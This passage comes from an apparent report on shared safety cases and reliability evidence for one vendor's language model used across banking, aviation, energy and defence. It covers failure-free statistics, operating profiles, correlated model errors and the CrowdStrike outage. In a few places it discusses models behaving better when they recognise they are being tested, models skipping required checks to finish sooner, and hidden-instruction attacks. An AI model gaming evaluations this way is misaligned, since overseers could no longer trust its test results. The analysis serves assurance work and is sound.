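| The bank's files are messier than the vendor's test documents | The bank checks 500 of its own files | Answered if it finds about 20 misreadings or fewer |
| The vendor trained the model on the test documents | An outside tester keeps half of them secret | Answered until the secret half leaks |
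| A sentence elsewhere on the page changes how the model reads a date | The vendor tests pages with distracting sentences, but can't try them all | Open |
| Military testers find a fault in date reading and classify it | The bank may never hear of it | Open |

The launch can go ahead with a defeater still open. The bank might accept the third defeater because its other checks limit the damage, as long as a named person makes that decision and gives a reason.

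The method still depends on who writes the objections, or defeaters. A team that wants the product approved can list only weak ones and answer them all. The bank already employs people to provide effective challenge, and they could write the defeaters for both the contract and the core module. Military testers could do the same for the armed service.

McDermid and colleagues see merit in a stronger version, in which the developer presents a safety case to the regulator and an opposing team presents a risk case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan are more skeptical in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They say Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who first proposed risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Habli co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups.

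### Safety cases as paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The independent adviser had endorsed the work without reading the main reports.

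The Nimrod accident is especially relevant to a shared case because several organizations worked on the aircraft's safety case, and each could assume that another had been careful. A bank could likewise attach the vendor's core module to its own file without reading the list of known limits. AI makes this worse because a vendor's model can write a fluent 200-page safety case in minutes. Barrett and colleagues warn that such documents can look coherent even if no person understands the system.

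They would therefore have the decision-maker write a personal statement of understanding and back it up with tests. The decision-maker has to explain the argument, reason with it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it and revise it. At the bank, an examiner might ask the responsible executive what would happen if half of next year's files were in Spanish. An executive who had read the core module would answer that the vendor's error rates no longer applied. The executive also lists what he or she doesn't understand and says whether it matters to the decision.

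Writing these statements made members of the RobotCorp team, who had built the case, admit gaps in their own understanding. But the team didn't try the tests, so nobody yet knows whether the tests would expose an executive who had merely memorized the summary. Bloomfield also helped create Assurance 2.0, so this is a trial by the method's developers.

Another problem is that there is still little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues accept that organizations adopt them because they seem sensible, and call for more case studies. A shared case for four sectors would be harder to evaluate than most because the vendor's customers would rarely have a comparable system without a safety case.

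### Weaknesses in AI developers' safety cases

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI developers use the term without following enough of the method. They object that developers usually write the case after training and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aerospace, by comparison, engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout the design, and tests are one part of the evidence.

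The core module has this weakness because its error rates come from tests of a finished model, and the vendor doesn't explain which training decisions made the model good or bad at reading dates. The vendor could add a record of those decisions, such as why it included scanned forms in the training data. But it trained the model before the bank described its use, so it can't show that it designed the model with money laundering in mind. The sector modules can meet the objection better, because the airline's supplier can explain why it took the flight-level calculation away from the model.

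Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published case for offering evidence that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim. "The model misread six dates in 10,000, so it can review the bank's files" would have the same flaw. The contract supplies the missing argument by requiring the bank to state why the vendor's documents resemble its own and how many errors it can tolerate.

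Their most serious objection to a modular design is that splitting a case into components makes it harder to judge the whole. They make this point about a proposal for a separate safety case for a model's early training, whose effects depend on what developers do later. The same problem can arise between a vendor and a customer. Suppose the vendor adds a filter that blocks suspicious text and cuts the success rate of hidden instructions from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. This strengthens the security claim in the core module, but the filter also removes some payment descriptions that mention drugs or weapons, so the assistant stops noticing one of the bank's 50 laundering methods. Reviewers who checked each module separately could approve both.

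The bank would catch the problem if it reran all 1,000 test files after the change, including those for claims that the vendor's notice didn't mention. The contract should therefore require a test of the complete system after every change to the core, even if all the guarantees still match. This retesting gives up some of the savings that made the modular design attractive.

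## Does a good record in one sector count in another?

Customers could avoid some of that retesting if they could count one another's experience. Suppose the vendor tells an armed service that a grid operator has used the same model 30,000 times without a failure. The armed service can count that record as some evidence that the model is reliable, but if it uses the model differently, the 30,000 uses may count for only as much as 750 of its own.

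### What a clean record proves

A record without failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 uses without a failure (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so 3,000 tests of the maintenance planner without a failure would give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After n independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

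By this rule, supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait ten billion hours on average to see one failure in a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions.

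Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, if an observer knows nothing else about it. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give it the same chance of lasting a billion more.

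Rarely used systems are easier to test, because testers can run years of use in a few days. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that gets ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, while one that gets a single input a month would need only 16 days to meet the same reliability target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A computer might run 3,000 outage requests in an hour, but an engineer would need about six weeks to check the answers at five minutes each.

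A popular hosted model might answer 3 billion requests in a few days, so the vendor has plenty of uses to count. But nobody checks most of the answers, and an unnoticed failure looks like a success in the record.

The general safety standard IEC 61508 allows this kind of calculation only if the tests have the same mix of cases as real use, each run is independent of the others, and the testers can detect every failure. The computerized protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station suited this method. Testers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. They could easily tell whether it had responded correctly, because it was supposed to shut down the reactor.

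### Moving the record to another sector

A system's operating profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in use, and how often each occurs. Suppose the grid operator's 30,000 clean uses were outage requests, 99% typed and 1% handwritten. The armed service wants the same version to read maintenance records, 60% typed and 40% handwritten.

| | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator's share | 99% | 1% |
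| Grid operator's clean uses | 29,700 | 300 |
| Armed service's share | 60% | 40% |
| New share divided by old share | 0.61 | 40 |

The grid operator's bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying this by 40, the largest ratio in the last row, gives the armed service's bound of 4 in 1,000.

All the model's failures might involve handwriting. The grid operator's record includes only 300 handwritten requests, all handled without failure, so the failure rate on handwriting could be as high as 3/300, or 1%. That rate would mean 1 failure in 10,000 documents for the grid operator, where 1% of documents are handwritten, and 4 in 1,000 for the armed service, where 40% are.

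The 95% bound rules out any combination of failure rates that would have produced more than about three expected failures in the grid operator's 30,000 uses. A 1% rate on handwriting already accounts for all three, so a skeptic can't add failures on typed documents without lowering the handwriting rate. Moving one of the three to typed documents would lower the armed service's total, because the typed record is so much longer that one failure in it implies a much lower rate.

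*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) proves this rule for any number of classes and shows that it amounts to discarding the tests that don't fit the new profile. The armed service keeps all 300 handwritten documents but only 450 typed ones, which matches its 40/60 mix and leaves 750 uses. The bound from 750 clean uses is again 4 in 1,000.

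The record can still save the armed service a lot of work. To reach the grid operator's bound of 1 in 10,000, the armed service needs 12,000 handwritten documents and 18,000 typed ones, all processed without error. The grid operator has already supplied 300 of the handwritten documents and more than enough typed ones, so the armed service has to test 11,700 handwritten documents instead of all 30,000.

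Relatively few extra tests of rare cases can make a record much easier to transfer. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, only six of 3,000 tests covered the rarest class. If that class became ten percentage points more common, the bound would rise 51-fold, from about 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 100. (An exact calculation gives 4 in 100, because the simple rule is conservative.) With another 300 tests of that class, the same change would raise the bound only to about 2 in 1,000. A vendor that expects customers in several sectors could therefore test handwriting heavily even if its first customer hardly uses it.

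The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both customers use the same version with the same settings.
- Every document belongs to a known class.
- The failure rate within each class is the same for both customers.
- The uses are independent.
- Somebody noticed every failure.

The third assumption is doubtful even in this simple case, because a mechanic's pencil note on an oil-stained card may be harder to read than a line crew's form, although both count as handwriting.

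The 300 handwritten requests may also not be independent. They might come from 30 crew leaders who wrote ten each. If the model can read either all of a person's handwriting or none of it, the requests count as only 30 tests, and the armed service's bound rises to about 4 in 100.

### Adding prior beliefs

With a Bayesian method, an assessor states a belief before seeing the results and then revises it. In conservative versions, the assessor states only a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about whether the tests are independent in the calculation, instead of assuming that they are.

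Suppose an assessor starts out 50% sure that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 handwritten documents, and has no opinion on how bad it might otherwise be. After 300 independent uses without a failure, the assessor can be about 94% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. An assessor who started out 90% sure could be about 99% sure.

The starting belief needs a good reason, because it strongly affects the conclusion when the record is short. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

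A count of successful sectors is even weaker evidence than a count of successful uses. Littlewood and Strigini applied a standard formula to methods that have always worked before. After n successes in n independent attempts, an observer who knows nothing else should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A vendor that had succeeded in aviation, energy and finance could therefore claim an 80% chance of success in defense, but only if the four sectors were similar enough to count as repeated trials.

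### Why language models are harder

Engineers can list the emergencies that a reactor protection system has to handle, but nobody has a complete list of input classes for a language model. People might sort documents by length, language and handwriting when the model's errors depend on something else, such as a phrase three paragraphs before the date.

Types of input that the first customer never encountered raise the bound on the second customer's error rate the most. Suppose 2% of the armed service's records contain a type of stock number that the grid operator doesn't use. Even if the grid operator has processed a million requests, its results can't rule out that the model gets every one of those records wrong, so the bound can't be lower than 2%.

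An older method, from *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), avoids sorting the inputs. It adjusts the bound according to how often each segment of the program's code runs in the new setting compared with the old one. Like structural coverage, this method fails on an ordinary neural network because every input runs all of the code. The ratios would all be 1, and the grid operator's bound would appear to hold unchanged for the armed service.

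Each new version also starts a new record. If the vendor replaced its model every six weeks, a customer with 30,000 uses a year would have about 3,500 on each version. The bound for each version would be about 9 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The customer can't assume the new version is at least as good as the old one, since a correction can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a correction except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

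Some models also recognize when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and advised readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

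If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the tests it recognizes are a kind of input that never occurs in real use. Suppose it recognizes 90% of 30,000 tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Even if all 30,000 results are clean, only the other 3,000 are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters most for behavior it can adjust, such as whether it skips a required check to finish sooner. Recognizing a test won't necessarily help a model read a smudged digit it otherwise couldn't. The grid operator's record has an advantage because it comes from real work. But people usually check real work less thoroughly than test answers, so they may miss more failures.

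### Two checks built on one model

A customer that can't show that one model is reliable enough may add a second check. The bank could have one assistant review each file and another, with different instructions, recheck every file the first marks for closing. Suppose each misses one laundering case in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one case in a million.

If both assistants use the same base model, some of their mistakes will have the same cause. Engineers often describe this with a beta factor (β), which is the share of each channel's failures that hit both channels. If each channel fails at rate p, both fail together at a rate of about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

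| Beta factor | Both fail together | Improvement over one assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | None |

With a beta factor of just 10%, the bank gets 1% of the benefit it would calculate by assuming that the assistants fail independently. Even if each assistant failed only once in 100,000 times, the same beta factor would mean that both failed together only about ten times less often than a single assistant would fail.

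Nobody has published a beta factor for this arrangement. It would probably be low for random errors and close to 100% for errors caused by a gap in the base model's training, such as failing to recognize a laundering method.

Ordinary testing can easily miss shared failures. Butler and Finelli imagined three versions of a program that vote on each answer. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

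### Do different models make different mistakes?

The bank could buy the second assistant from another vendor, which should help, but less than the bank might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to give the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

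Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of their shared mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that bought those two as independent checks would have gained almost nothing, and it couldn't have foreseen this from the vendors' public information.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families by having pairs judge the same statements. They give a formula for how often both models accept a false statement, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

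p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the two error rates are equal and small, ρ is almost the same as the beta factor. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families when they used one method of reading the models' internal activity. If these figures held for assistants that fail one time in 1,000, which the study didn't test, the second assistant would reduce failures by a factor of about three or four.

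Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A lower correlation between the models' errors isn't enough, because a second model from another family may make different mistakes but also more of them.

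Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The bank could ask both assistants whether one payment is larger than another, and then whether it is smaller. If both assistants answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check can't detect errors when both assistants are consistently wrong, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

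Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so by a standard formula the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The same measure gave 5.8 for human annotators. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" were probably reasonable readings.

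*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true ratio could be noticeably higher or lower.

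Redundancy can still be worthwhile. In 1986, the researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written separately by 27 people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. But taking a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three had none. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a customer could rewrite.

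*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit. Across 224 programming problems, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

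A second channel that isn't a language model looks more promising. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that, on one problem, pairing a human-written program with one from a commercial model improved reliability by a factor of about 1,250. This result is for code, not for reading bank files, but it supports designs in which the model's work must pass an engineering study or a conventional check on dates.

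### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters had system outages on the same day, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers' staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

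The update was a small file that listed suspicious activity for CrowdStrike's program to look for. It required the program to check 21 values, but the program received only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. CrowdStrike's clean record therefore included no cases in which the program needed the 21st value.

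Some customers had set the main program to stay one or two versions behind. They received the faulty file anyway, because the setting didn't apply to that kind of file. An AI customer that pins the version of its model but not of the filters and instructions around it runs a similar risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list the outage among whole-system failures, which they say often happen because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. An airline that assessed only its crew-scheduling software might never have considered the security program on the same computers. A bank's review of its own models would not show that an airline depends on the same supplier.

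A bad model update would be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike knew within minutes that something was wrong because computers were visibly crashing. If an update made a model misread one more date in 1,000, all four customers could keep using the model for weeks without noticing.

### Finding faults sooner

Sharing a model also has a safety benefit, because a busy customer can find a fault before it harms the others. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. An airline that uses the model 200 times a day would take 500 days on average to encounter it, while a bank that uses it on 10,000 files a day would take about ten days. If the bank reported the fault immediately, the airline would have only about a 2% chance of encountering it before the warning.

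Some faults are so rare that a single customer will probably never see them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. 5,000 customers together would see such a fault about once a year.

The benefit depends on the fault affecting both the bank's files and the airline's requests, and on bank staff noticing it. If they recognized only one error in ten, the warning would take about 100 days to arrive on average, and the airline's chance of encountering the fault first would rise to about 17%.

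Pooled experience therefore helps most with rare faults that cause one error at a time. It helps much less when a faulty update reaches every customer on the same day, because they all discover the fault as it harms them. A vendor can reduce this risk by releasing each update in stages, first to office users who can tolerate mistakes, then to the bank and finally to the control room. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these files after its outage. The grid operator would still need its own tests, because office documents may not contain the cases that matter in a control room.

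The four customers would also need a way to share what they find. American industries already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers, including one for banks and one that NERC runs for the electricity industry. These centers concentrate on attackers, so a report that a model confuses O and 0 wouldn't have an obvious place there. For the four customers, a useful report would contain at least the following:

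| Content | Example | What another customer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | 7.2 with the standard filter | Check whether it uses the same one |
| Task and type of input | Reading dates in typed English forms | Judge whether its own inputs are similar |
| Error | The model reads 03/04 as April 3 | Search its own records for the same mistake |
| How staff found it | A planner compared the schedule with the original request | Estimate how many errors staff missed |
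| Number of uses, by type of input | 41,000 typed forms and 200 handwritten ones | Calculate a rate and adjust it to its own mix |

People also need to feel safe reporting mistakes. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A bank employee who reported that the assistant had closed the wrong file would need similar protection, and so would the bank. The reports would have to leave out customers' names, suspicious activity reports and classified details, but most errors in reading a date or a code can be described without them.

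The vendor could collect the reports, since it already promises in its core module to disclose serious faults. But it would have a commercial reason to play them down, so a neutral organization would be a better choice. That organization would have to collect the number of uses as well as the errors. If a bank reported ten errors in 3 million uses and an airline reported two in 6,000, the bank's application might look worse from the error counts alone, even though the airline's error rate would be 100 times higher.
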